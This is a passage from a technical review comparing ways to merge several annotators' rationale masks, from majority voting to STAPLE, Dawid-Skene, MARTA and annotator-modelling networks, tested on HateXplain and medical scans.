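| Majority | 0.684 | 0.562 | 0.859 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| Union | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.873 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
| SampleOneAgg | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.872 | 0.526 | 0.040 |

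Averaging gave the most accurate model and the least plausible explanations, and union did the reverse. Tsukamoto and Li suggest that union masks include uninformative words that hurt classification, while averaged masks give less clear guidance about which words to highlight. They consider SampleOneAgg a good compromise.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences in accuracy are hard to interpret. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained a similar model on this dataset with five different random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.007. With that much variation, the best and worst of five equally good rules would differ by about 0.016 on average if each were trained once. The actual gap was 0.021, or about 40 of the 1,924 test posts. *HateXplain* reports an accuracy of 0.690 for BERT trained without rationales, which is in the middle of Tsukamoto and Li's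 range. Token F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across Eilertsen and colleagues' seeds, so the differences in plausibility are probably not due to the seed.

Tsukamoto and Li, like Mathew and colleagues, also left out the 919 posts for which the three annotators chose three different labels, since these had no majority label to train on. These may be among the posts where the choice of rule matters most. Of the remaining posts, 7,814 have a majority label of "normal" and so have no highlights to combine. The rules could therefore produce different masks for at most 59% of the posts in the experiment.

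An earlier experiment with the same model and dataset supports some of these results and contradicts others. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022) introduced the intersection mask ("conservative" attention) and the union mask ("lenient" attention) for this dataset.

| Rule | Accuracy, Mehra and colleagues | Accuracy, Tsukamoto and Li | Token F1, Mehra and colleagues | Token F1, Tsukamoto and Li |
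|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.567 | 0.448 |
| Intersection | 0.700 | 0.685 | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Union | 0.680 | 0.676 | 0.556 | 0.579 |

In both experiments, intersection beat union on accuracy and union beat intersection on token F1, but averaging had the worst token F1 in one experiment and the best in the other. Mehra and colleagues reported large gains in plausibility from their new masks, but they measured those gains against the 0.411 that Mathew and colleagues had published for averaging, not against the 0.567 from their own run. Three implementations of the same rule range from 0.411 to 0.567, a wider spread than Tsukamoto and Li found between different rules.

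SampleOneAgg's results are another reason to doubt that averaging itself makes explanations less plausible. With three annotators, a token that one marked is only in the union mask, so SampleOneAgg's target for it is 1 a third of the time. A token that two marked is in the union and majority masks, so its target is 1 two thirds of the time. The expected target therefore equals the average mask, and because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the expected loss equals the loss on the average mask. Yet SampleOneAgg had a token F1 of 0.569, almost the same as Mehra and colleagues' result for averaging, while Tsukamoto and Li's own averaged masks scored 0.448.

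Something other than the rule probably explains the difference. One possibility is the softmax that Mathew and colleagues applied to averaged masks. Without adjustment, it gives a word that everyone marked only 2.7 times the weight of a word that nobody marked. Posts in the dataset average about 23 words. If everyone marked the same five words and no others in a post of that length, 57% of the target would fall on the 18 unmarked words. Mathew and colleagues added a temperature setting to concentrate the target on the marked words, and a different temperature could produce quite different explanations. Tsukamoto and Li followed the earlier papers' settings but don't report a temperature.

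Union's advantage in plausibility may also depend on the training method and the scoring. Tsukamoto and Li compared each model's highlights with all three annotators' highlights, so a word that only one person marked may still have counted as a match, which would favour union. Muscato and colleagues compared union and majority masks under two training methods, using a single seed. Union had the higher token F1 (0.534 against 0.504) with a method that first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the rationale, but majority scored higher (0.651 against 0.612) with Eilertsen and colleagues' attention loss. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, also trained models on union and intersection masks from this dataset.

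### When a majority vote is justified

The main argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each person has the same chance of being right, above ½, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers), and the probability approaches 1. For three people who are each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability e³ + 3e²(1 − e). Voting therefore lowers an individual error rate of 20% to 10.4%, but raises one of 60% to 64.8%, because it amplifies errors that most people make.

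For a mask, the question is whether each token belongs in the rationale. Suppose that it has a right answer, that annotators have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, and that their errors are independent. If a 23-word post contains five words that truly belong in the mask, the three rules would do this on average:

| Rule | Of the 5 words that belong | Of the 18 words that don't |
|---|---|---|
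| Intersection | keeps 1.7 | keeps 0.02 |
| Majority | keeps 3.9 | keeps 0.5 |
| Union | keeps 4.9 | keeps 4.9 |

Majority voting does well under these assumptions. Half of the union mask is noise, and the intersection mask is missing most of the evidence.

For majority voting to help, annotators have to be right more often than not about the words that belong as well as the words that don't. Overall accuracy can hide a failure on the words that belong. Someone who marked nothing would still be right about the 18 of the 23 words that don't belong, or 78%, and three such people would produce an empty majority mask. If people mark sparingly, so that each has only a 40% chance of marking a word that belongs, a majority of three keeps that word only 35% of the time, while union keeps it 78% of the time. Union can therefore be the better rule when the instructions ask for just enough words to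 justify a label.

Annotators' errors may not be independent even if the annotators never talk to each other, because they read the same post, follow the same instructions and notice the same things. For example, all three might highlight a slur that the post is quoting in order to criticise it. If annotators always make the same errors, three of them are no better than one. Considering misleading posts separately might restore independence, but the typical annotator is more likely to be wrong than right on those posts, so adding annotators there makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a basic tension between the theorem's two assumptions.

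The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. This is a reasonable assumption when people disagree because some of them made mistakes, but much less so when they have given different sound arguments for a label, since "soup" belongs in one good explanation of the restaurant review and not in another. When people differ in their values, a majority vote may still be a fair way to choose a policy, but the theorem is no reason to think the outcome is more accurate.

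Even when there is a right answer, giving everyone an equal vote can waste a good annotator's work. If one person labels 95% of tokens correctly and two others label 60% correctly, with independent errors, the majority vote labels 82% correctly. The developer would do better to ignore the other two, if they could tell which annotator was the good one.

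## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability: STAPLE and its critics

Medical imaging researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years because they often have no correct outline to check annotators against. The only outlines of a tumour in a living patient are the ones experts draw, and experts draw them differently. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) cites a study in which experts' outlines of brain lesions varied by about 10% in volume. Multiple sclerosis lesions are especially hard to outline because their edges are unclear on scans.

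Researchers can test software on phantoms, physical objects or simulated images of known shape, but Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004) pointed out in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* that phantoms don't capture the variety of real scans and patients. Their algorithm, STAPLE, takes several annotators' outlines of the same image and estimates the true outline and each annotator's accuracy together. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a consensus recommendation from European radiology and cancer research organisations, describes STAPLE as widely used and advises combining as many manual outlines as possible.

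### The Dawid-Skene model

STAPLE is a version of an older statistical model, which Dawid and Skene (1979) described in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often doctors make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), starts with a guess. It then alternates between estimating each doctor's error rates from the likely true responses and estimating the true responses from those error rates, until the answers stop changing. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

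In their model, each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true category. The model can therefore correct for biases as well as general carelessness. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which three people choose between two senses of a word, and the first sense is correct 20% of the time. When two people choose the first sense and one chooses the second, the model gives the first sense a probability of only 0.11, because the person who disagreed is more accurate and the other two often choose the first sense by mistake. Annotators whose answers are unrelated to the truth don't affect the result. Someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, provided that not too many annotators are always wrong.

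Estimating error rates this way takes at least three annotators when the questions are yes-or-no. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of unknowns with the amount of data. The unknowns are the 2m error rates of m annotators and the share of true yeses. The annotators' answers can form 2ᵐ patterns, whose frequencies supply 2ᵐ − 1 independent numbers. Two annotators give five unknowns and three numbers, so the model has no unique solution. Three annotators give seven of each, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns but leaves no data for testing the model's assumptions. Four annotators supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns.

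Developers can use fewer annotators if they already have correct answers for some items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model to combine the labels of just two annotators, both language models, and initializes its estimates with 400 human labels.

### STAPLE's two steps

A mask has only two categories, so the confusion matrix reduces to sensitivity and specificity. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls this the "two-coin" version of the model. Let aᵢ be annotator i's sensitivity, bᵢ their specificity, and π the prior, which is the share of tokens or pixels expected to be in the true mask. As before, rᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator i marked token j and 0 otherwise.

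The expectation step calculates Wⱼ, the probability that token j belongs in the true mask:

Wⱼ = π·Yⱼ ÷ [π·Yⱼ + (1 − π)·Nⱼ]

Yⱼ is the probability of the annotators' marks if the token belongs, which is the product of aᵢ for everyone who marked the token and 1 − aᵢ for everyone who didn't. Nⱼ is the probability of the same marks if the token doesn't belong, which is the product of 1 − bᵢ for everyone who marked it and bᵢ for everyone who didn't. Both products assume that annotators make their errors independently.

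The maximisation step then recalculates each annotator's accuracy:

aᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼ·rᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ Wⱼ

bᵢ = Σⱼ (1 − Wⱼ)(1 − rᵢⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ (1 − Wⱼ)

These are the ordinary definitions of sensitivity and specificity, except that a token with a W of 0.7 counts as 70% in the mask and 30% out of it. The final mask normally keeps every token whose W is at least 0.5 after the last round.

In log-odds form, the expectation step is a weighted vote. The log-odds that a token belongs in the rationale start at ln(π ÷ (1 − π)). Each annotator who marked the token adds ln(aᵢ ÷ (1 − bᵢ)), and each who didn't adds ln((1 − aᵢ) ÷ bᵢ), which is normally negative.

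Suppose annotator A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. A mark from A adds 2.89 to the log-odds that a token belongs in the rationale, and a mark from B or C adds 1.79. Leaving a token unmarked subtracts 2.25 if A does it but only 0.81 if B or C does, because B and C each miss 40% of the tokens that belong. The table shows the resulting probabilities for two priors.

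| Who marked the token | W, prior of 0.2 | W, prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A and one other | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| B and C only | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| A only | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| B or C alone | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Nobody | 0.01 | 0.01 |

STAPLE gives A's opinion almost the same weight as B's and C's together. With a prior of 0.2, the mask leaves out both disputed tokens, and with a prior of 0.3 it includes both. Majority voting would keep the token that B and C marked and drop the one that A marked. STAPLE would do the same only with a prior between about 0.21 and 0.22. The prior, which is the assumed density of evidence, therefore decides the disputed cases here. The original algorithm sets it to the average share of pixels that the annotators marked, which depends on how generously they mark.

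The cut-off also affects the resulting mask. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* describes a dataset whose developers used a software package's default cut-off of 0.95 instead of ½. In the example with a prior of 0.2, this cut-off would keep only the tokens that all three annotators marked (the intersection mask).

Now suppose that these figures are only starting estimates and that the three people have annotated one 20-word post. All three marked the same two words, A alone marked a third, B and C marked a fourth, and nobody marked the other 16. With the prior fixed at 0.2, the algorithm goes through these values:

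| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| A's specificity | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B's and C's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| B's and C's specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| W for the word only A marked | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| W for the word B and C marked | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A started as the best annotator and ended as the worst because of two words. B and C marked the same words, so each raised the other's estimated accuracy. The algorithm returns the majority mask and a confident but poorly founded estimate of A's accuracy.

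### Early tests

*Validation of Image Segmentation and Expert Quality with an Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2002), a forerunner of the STAPLE paper, reports tests of the method on images with a known answer. In one test, the true region was a square. One simulated expert outlined it exactly, and the other two placed it ten columns too far left and ten columns too far right. The algorithm recovered the square and correctly estimated that the first expert was perfect and the other two had a sensitivity of 0.88. Majority voting would also have recovered the square, since every pixel in it has at least two votes and no pixel outside it has more than one. The test therefore supports the accuracy estimates but doesn't show that weighting improves the combined mask.

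A better case for weighting came from five outlines of part of a prostate. The final mask contained every pixel with at least three votes, plus some with only two votes when both came from the better outlines. Warfield and colleagues noted that no simple voting rule can produce this mask, but they had no true outline to show that it was more accurate. One expert also drew all five outlines, so the differences were presumably accidental drawing errors, the kind of disagreement STAPLE assumes.

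Kats, Goldberger and Greenspan (2019), in *A Soft STAPLE Algorithm Combined with Anatomical Knowledge*, tested how the method of combining experts' outlines affects a model trained on the result. They used scans of 15 multiple sclerosis patients, each with seven experts' outlines, and trained a network on the combined masks. Networks trained on ordinary STAPLE masks had an average Dice score of 54.3% against the individual experts' outlines. Kats and colleagues then added a border of similar-looking pixels to each expert's outline, with a value of 0.3 instead of 1, and adapted STAPLE to accept such values. This raised the score to 56.1%, mainly because the network found more of the lesions. Adding the border after combining the outlines lowered the score to 52.2%. They didn't train a network on majority masks, so the experiment doesn't show whether STAPLE works better than majority voting.

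### When STAPLE becomes a threshold

STAPLE's main selling point is that it uses information about who marked each pixel, but Van Leemput and Sabuncu showed in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (2014) that its result often depends only on how many people did. They proved that with many annotators, or with large regions on which everyone agrees, STAPLE approximately thresholds the average mask.

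The agreed regions have this effect because most of a scan is background that everyone correctly leaves blank, so everyone's estimated specificity is close to 1 and the annotators look alike. These regions also lower the threshold. Doubling the area of blank background around an organ roughly halves both the rate of false marks and the prior. The two changes cancel out for a pixel that one annotator marked, but the odds that a pixel belongs to the organ double if two annotators marked it and quadruple if three did. Cropping the scan differently can therefore change the mask even when the annotators' marks are the same.

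Van Leemput and Sabuncu tested this on brain scans. Their "raters" were other people's hand-labelled scans, which software had warped to fit the brain in question. When they ran the original algorithm on whole images, its masks were almost identical to a thresholded average:

| Number of annotators | Threshold on the average mask | Roughly how many must mark a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 2 |
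| 15 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 37 | 0.14 | 6 |

The masks moved towards the union as the number of annotators grew. This can be reasonable, because a few marks are strong evidence if people almost never mark background by mistake. But a developer could get the same mask by counting votes, and would then know the threshold.

One remedy is to run the algorithm only on disputed pixels. *Label Fusion Strategy Selection* reports that this significantly improves STAPLE's results. However, Van Leemput and Sabuncu found that after the agreed pixels are removed, about half of the rest belong to the structure, and a mask with inside and outside swapped explains the annotators' marks nearly as well as the correct one. The swapped mask implies that every annotator is worse than chance, and the variant they call Restricted does not rule this out.

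With five annotators, the Restricted variant failed to find the model's best solution in 55% of cases. Missing the best solution could help, though, because with 15 or 37 annotators that solution was close to an inverted mask in over 20% of cases. In those cases, STAPLE gave a sensible mask only because it got stuck before reaching the best solution.

The Advanced variant also removes the agreed pixels, but it assumes in advance that annotators are probably better than chance, which stopped the model from preferring inverted masks. With five annotators, restarting this variant from other values found a better solution in 23% of cases. Even the best accuracy estimates didn't always give the best mask. Van Leemput and Sabuncu also searched for the most probable mask directly, without first estimating anyone's accuracy. With five annotators, their masks were on average more than 100,000 times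 as probable under the model as STAPLE's, but they didn't report whether the masks were closer to the true anatomy.

### Small regions and simulated annotators

He measured accuracy directly by simulating both the images and the annotators. Each image had a bright shape on a dark background. The five annotators drew its edge slightly too far in or out and mislabelled random pixels. He then shrank the shape and compared each combined mask with the truth, using the Dice score.

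| Share of the image inside the shape | Majority voting | STAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.932 | 0.911 |
| 19.6% | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 9.3% | 0.885 | 0.431 |
| 4.9% | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| 0.5% | 0.556 | 0.046 |

Majority voting scored higher than STAPLE at every shape size, and much higher for small shapes. He blames a feedback loop in which STAPLE marks fewer and fewer pixels until the mask is empty. The scores don't fit this explanation very well, because an empty mask would have a Dice score of 0. When the shape fills 4.9% of the image, a mask covering the whole shape and a quarter of the background would score about 0.29, which is close to the actual result. STAPLE was probably marking too many pixels, which fits the drift towards the union. In another of He's experiments, with three annotators, STAPLE's mask was exactly the union mask in every run.

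The simulation is also unusually favorable to majority voting. It scatters false marks independently across the background, so three out of five annotators will rarely mark the same wrong pixel. Real experts tend to disagree along edges, where their mistakes may well coincide. The advice from He to use majority voting by default for up to ten annotators is reasonable, but the size of the gap may not carry over to real scans.

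He's figure for failed searches needs even more caution. He ran STAPLE from 20 different starting values and counted a run as suboptimal if it ended well below the best of the 20. The rate was 95% regardless of the number of annotators. That is 19 out of 20, the highest rate this design allows, since the best run can't count as suboptimal. He also varied the prior between runs, so the runs may have been solving slightly different problems. With ten annotators, the masks were nearly the same whatever the starting value.

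He also trained a neural network that receives the image and the annotators' masks. It learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each annotator and turns that embedding into a reliability weight. On new images, its Dice score was 0.999, compared with 0.836 for majority voting and 0.817 for STAPLE. It gave the lowest weight, 0.463, to an annotator who labelled at random in a fifth of the images, and gave the others weights from 0.551 to 0.675.

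However, the network had two large advantages. It was trained on the true masks, which developers don't have when they need to combine annotations. It also received the image, where the shape has a brightness of 0.7, the background 0, and the noise a standard deviation of only 0.08. Keeping every pixel brighter than 0.35 would recover the shape almost perfectly without any annotations. The weights show that a network can identify an unreliable annotator, but this ability contributed little to the score of 0.999.

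He's final experiment used conformal prediction, a method for attaching guarantees to uncertain predictions. The developer uses pixels with known labels to find a cut-off at which the set of labels the model considers plausible includes the true one a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. For new pixels, the method returns "inside", "outside" or both, and a person can check the ones with both. At a target of 95%, the sets contained the true label 95.3% of the time, and 16.8% of pixels got both labels. Lowering the target to 90% reduced these figures to 91.7% and 3.1%. This method would be useful for flagging disputed words in a rationale, but it requires some words whose correct label is known, and those labels would have to come from another person's judgment.

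### Whether the method suits text

An organ in a scan covers thousands of pixels, whereas a post in HateXplain has about 23 words and two or three rationales. Suppose five of those words belong in the mask and an annotator's sensitivity is 0.7. Even if the developer knew the true mask, an estimate of sensitivity from this one post would have a standard error of about 0.2. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 84 words that belong in the mask, or 17 posts, and more if annotators mark whole phrases, because neighbouring words then aren't independent evidence.

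The developer therefore has to pool each annotator's marks across many posts. This is possible only if the dataset records who made each mark and the same people annotated enough posts. Pooling would probably have prevented the reversal in the 20-word example. If B and C really are less accurate than A and make their mistakes independently, they will seldom mark the same wrong word, and A's higher accuracy should become clear over hundreds of posts.

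Pooling also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every post, but someone may recognise slurs against one group and miss those against another. In a simulation of a similar situation, three of six annotators were accurate on the left half of an image and the other three on the right. STAPLE gave each person a single sensitivity and specificity for the whole image, and its Dice score was 0.504, compared with 0.789 for majority voting. A variant that estimates accuracy separately for each part of the image scored even lower (0.442), because it pulled its local estimates towards the poor overall ones. Estimating reliability separately for each topic might cause the same problem, since each annotator would have labelled few posts per topic.

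The two-parameter model is most useful when annotators have different marking habits. Someone who marks only the essential words has low sensitivity and high specificity, so the model gives their marks a lot of weight and their omissions little. The reverse is true of someone who highlights half the post. Majority voting gives both people's marks the same weight.

The model can also set a sensible voting threshold when annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity. Suppose three annotators mark a post in which five of 23 words belong in the true mask. If each has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, a word needs two marks to reach a W of ½, so the result is the majority mask. If they mark sparingly, with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.98, a single mark gives a W of 0.68, so the result is the union mask. This adjustment is right, but the developer has to estimate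 sensitivity and specificity without knowing the true mask, and could get much the same benefit by looking at how many words people usually mark.

### How a consistent minority becomes an error

STAPLE assumes that there is one true mask, so when annotators disagree for sound reasons, it can only represent their disagreement as inaccuracy.

Suppose every review in a dataset has 20 words, two of them complaints about the food and two about the service. Three annotators always mark the food words and a fourth always marks the service words. Nobody is careless, and both reasons justify a negative label. STAPLE can start by giving everyone a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, with a prior of 0.1, the average share of words marked. After one update, it estimates a sensitivity of 0.998 for each of the first three annotators and 0.002 for the fourth. The final mask contains only the food words.

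The model gives the fourth annotator's marks a negative weight. It estimates that this person is about 70 times as likely to mark a word that doesn't belong as one that does, so their mark on a word counts as evidence against it. Marking words at random would have had no effect. Someone who marks a random tenth of the words has a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.9, so each mark adds ln(0.1 ÷ 0.1), which is 0. Assuming that annotators are better than chance, as in the Advanced variant, would weaken the effect of the fourth annotator's marks, but it wouldn't put the service words in the mask.

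More data doesn't help. Pooling across posts reduces random error, but this annotator disagrees in the same way every time, so a thousand reviews only make the estimate that they are unreliable more certain. The model treats their consistency as evidence of unreliability, though it could show a developer that the annotator holds a real point of view.

Epidemiologists knew about this problem before STAPLE existed. Walter and Irwig noted that observers who often disagree with the majority aren't necessarily less accurate and may be using different criteria. They fitted the model to three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The second radiologist had an estimated sensitivity of 0.64, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 for the others, and also raised more false alarms. Walter and Irwig concluded that this radiologist was either less accurate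 or using a different diagnostic strategy. They added that the other two might be sharing errors with each other, which would make the second radiologist's accuracy look worse than it was. The readings alone weren't enough to determine which explanation was right.

A later examination might settle a disagreement about an X-ray, because the patient either has the condition or doesn't. No examination can settle whether the soup or the waiter is the real reason a review is negative. A developer could anchor the model with some rationales treated as correct, but annotators would then look reliable if they agreed with whoever wrote those rationales.

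### MARTA: one reliability score for labels and rationales

In *MARTA* (2021), Arous, Dolamic and colleagues applied reliability weighting to text rationales. They asked crowdworkers to label documents and pick out the passages that supported their labels. MARTA gives each worker a single reliability r between 0 and 1, which is the probability that they label a document correctly and also the probability that they correctly judge whether a sentence is evidence. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and important sentences, updating each worker's reliability, and training a classifier that uses attention to weight the sentences. The classifier's predictions feed into the next round of estimates, so MARTA, unlike STAPLE, takes the content of the text into account. When the true label of a training document is known, MARTA uses it.

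Arous and colleagues tested MARTA on two datasets. In Wiki-Tech, 58 workers judged whether 1,413 Wikipedia articles described a technology that companies commonly use. In the Amazon dataset, 449 workers judged whether 400 reviews were about books. The table compares MARTA with the best of eight other methods on each measure, with results averaged over ten runs.

| | MARTA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
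| Wiki-Tech, accuracy | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| Wiki-Tech, F1 | 0.680 | 0.618 |
| Amazon, accuracy | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Amazon, F1 | 0.960 | 0.952 |

The gain in F1 on Wiki-Tech is substantial, but the other gains are small. MARTA's accuracy had an average standard deviation across data splits of 0.044 on Wiki-Tech and 0.019 on Amazon, well above the differences in accuracy.

On Wiki-Tech, MARTA highlighted 71% of the sentences that workers had chosen, but only 22% of the sentences it highlighted were ones they had chosen. On Amazon, the figures were 61% and 27%. Arous and colleagues explain that workers usually picked one sentence, while MARTA picked several relevant ones. That may be true, but a model that also highlighted many irrelevant sentences would get similar figures.

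These results don't show that weighting workers by reliability helped. Arous and colleagues compared MARTA with an attention-only model and attribute MARTA's much better results to the weighting. But the attention-only model used no human rationales, so the gain could have come entirely from adding them. Another method in the comparison trained on the sentences most workers had chosen and reached an F1 of 0.432 on Wiki-Tech, but it used a different, older kind of network. A fair test would train MARTA's own classifier on majority rationales. Reliability estimates can also do harm when there is little data to base them on. On Wiki-Tech, the attention-only model was more accurate than MARTA when fewer than 30% of the true labels were available for training.

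A single score per worker also can't distinguish someone who marks too little from someone who marks too much, as STAPLE can. And it ties people's labels to their reasons, although Hong and colleagues found that agreement on one only weakly predicts agreement on the other. Suppose a worker's labels are correct 95% of the time, but their choice of sentences matches the estimated truth only half the time because they tend to notice different evidence. If both counted equally, their reliability would be about 0.73, and the weight of their label, as log-odds, would fall from 2.9 to 1.0. A worker with unusual reasons would therefore lose most of their influence over the labels.

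## Models that learn each annotator's way of marking

STAPLE and MARTA describe each person with one or two numbers and then merge everyone's marks. More ambitious methods train a network to predict what each annotator would mark on a particular input. The developer can then fill in masks that nobody drew, correct for each annotator's habits, or postpone merging the masks. Most of this work is on medical scans.

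### Confusion matrices inside the network

*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) builds the Dawid-Skene model into a neural network. A classifier outputs a vector p, which holds the probability of each possible true label. The network also learns a confusion matrix A for each annotator and predicts that annotator's label as A·p. Training compares this prediction with the label the annotator gave. All the images share the same classifier and matrices, so the method can work even if only one person labels each image.

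The difficulty is that different combinations of classifier and matrix can make identical predictions. Suppose an annotator highlights 60% of the insults in a set of posts and 10% of the other words. At least three accounts fit these marks:

| Account | Chance that an insult belongs in the mask | Chance that another word belongs | Annotator's sensitivity | Annotator's specificity | Sum of the two |
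|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator makes mistakes | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| The annotator is perfect and the words are debatable | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The true mask is everything except the insults | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Tanno and colleagues choose between such accounts by adding a penalty on the trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For a mask, the trace is sensitivity plus specificity, so the penalty favours the account in which the annotator makes mistakes over the one in which the words are debatable. On its own, the penalty would favour the inverted mask even more, so the method works only if annotators are better than chance on average. They start training with matrices that describe perfect annotators, which keeps it away from inverted solutions.

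They proved that if annotators are better than chance on average and the model fits their labels exactly, the matrices with the smallest trace are the true ones. The proof assumes that every item has one true label. If annotators can reasonably disagree about whether insults count as evidence, the penalty still leads the model to treat that disagreement as annotator error.

Tanno and colleagues tested the method on photographs in ten classes, with four simulated annotators who were right 45% of the time on average. When trained on all four labels for each image, their classifier was 81.2% accurate, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary classifier trained on majority votes. With one label per image, the accuracies were 77.7% and 36.0%. The penalty added only about one percentage point, so most of the gain came from modelling the annotators separately. The simulation suited the method, because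 each annotator confused the same classes at the same rates on every image. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators mostly disagree about difficult cases.

Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, let the errors depend on the image. Their network outputs a separate matrix for each annotator at every pixel, which is more realistic but makes the matrices harder to determine. Each annotator marks a pixel only once, but their matrix for that pixel has two unknown numbers. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the trace penalty and on what the network has learned from similar pixels elsewhere.

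### The LIDC-IDRI lung scans

Zhang, Tanno and colleagues tested their method on LIDC-IDRI, a public dataset of 1,018 lung scans in which four radiologists looked for lesions and outlined them. According to TCIA, the archive that hosts the dataset, each radiologist first read the scan alone, then reviewed their own marks alongside the other three's anonymised marks. They did not have to agree. Armato and colleagues, in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, examined 59 lesions that at least one radiologist had marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more after the second reading. Of these, 27 were marked by all four radiologists and 17 by only one.

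Both confusion-matrix methods assume that people annotate independently, but in this procedure the radiologists had seen each other's marks. Annotator models would also have trouble following one radiologist from scan to scan. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, note that twelve radiologists took part, so the four masks on one scan may come from different people than the four on the next.

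| How the network was trained | Dice score on LIDC-IDRI |
|---|---|
| Majority masks | 58.6% |
| STAPLE masks | 69.3% |
| Spatial STAPLE masks | 70.9% |
| One confusion matrix per annotator | 70.9% |
| A matrix per pixel, without the trace penalty | 71.3% |
| A matrix per pixel, with the trace penalty | 74.1% |

Zhang, Tanno and colleagues made the reference masks for this test with Spatial STAPLE, which lets annotators' accuracy vary across the image. This probably explains part of STAPLE's lead over majority voting. It also makes the result in the last row more impressive, because that network beat one trained on masks made the same way as the reference masks. But the researchers treated the annotators' masks as the work of four experts. If the order of those masks is arbitrary, each "annotator" is a mixture of several people, and the gain can't come from learning individuals' habits.

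### How MAGI works

These methods predict labels or outlines. *MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses several people's masks for rationale supervision. Its classifier decides whether a scan shows a nodule or tumour, and the masks train the classifier's Grad-CAM explanation. MAGI is designed for datasets in which some masks are missing and nobody recorded who drew the others.

MAGI represents each annotator by a latent vector that starts out random and changes during training, much like the embeddings in He's network. A generator takes this vector, features of the image and features of the consensus mask, which contains the pixels that at least half of the annotators marked, and produces an estimate of the mask that the annotator would have drawn. It generates a mask for every annotator on every image, so an image with two real masks can have four generated ones.

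To train the generator, MAGI has to work out which real mask belongs with which vector. It counts the pixels on which each real mask differs from each generated one and picks the pairing with the smallest total. For example, suppose an image has two real masks and three generated ones:

| | Generated mask 1 | Generated mask 2 | Generated mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mask X | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Real mask Y | 11 | 30 | 35 |

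Both real masks are closest to generated mask 1, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing X with 1 and Y with 2 gives a total of 40, while pairing X with 2 and Y with 1 gives 23, the lowest possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying every combination.

The full loss adds a third part to the usual two:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × explanation loss + 0.1 × generation loss

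The generation loss is the absolute difference between each real mask and its generated partner. The explanation loss is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

where dᵢ is the absolute difference between the Grad-CAM explanation and annotator i's generated mask, and wᵢ is a learned weight. The weights add up to 1.

Modelling each annotator separately therefore still merges their masks. Because the explanation loss uses absolute error, the explanation that minimises it for fixed weights is the weighted majority of the generated masks. With the three annotators who always mark the food words and the fourth who marks the service words, the generator could learn to reproduce the fourth person's masks, but with equal weights the loss would still train the classifier to highlight only the food words.

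### What the tests found

Zhang, Gu and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 lung images from LIDC-IDRI and on 40 pancreas images. They compared MAGI with simpler ways of using the masks:

| Training | Accuracy, lung | Accuracy, pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| One randomly chosen mask per image | 66.8% | 86.4% |
| Every mask, with the losses averaged | 67.1% | 88.9% |
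| Consensus mask | 67.4% | 88.8% |
| RES-G | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| MAGI | 69.0% | 90.0% |

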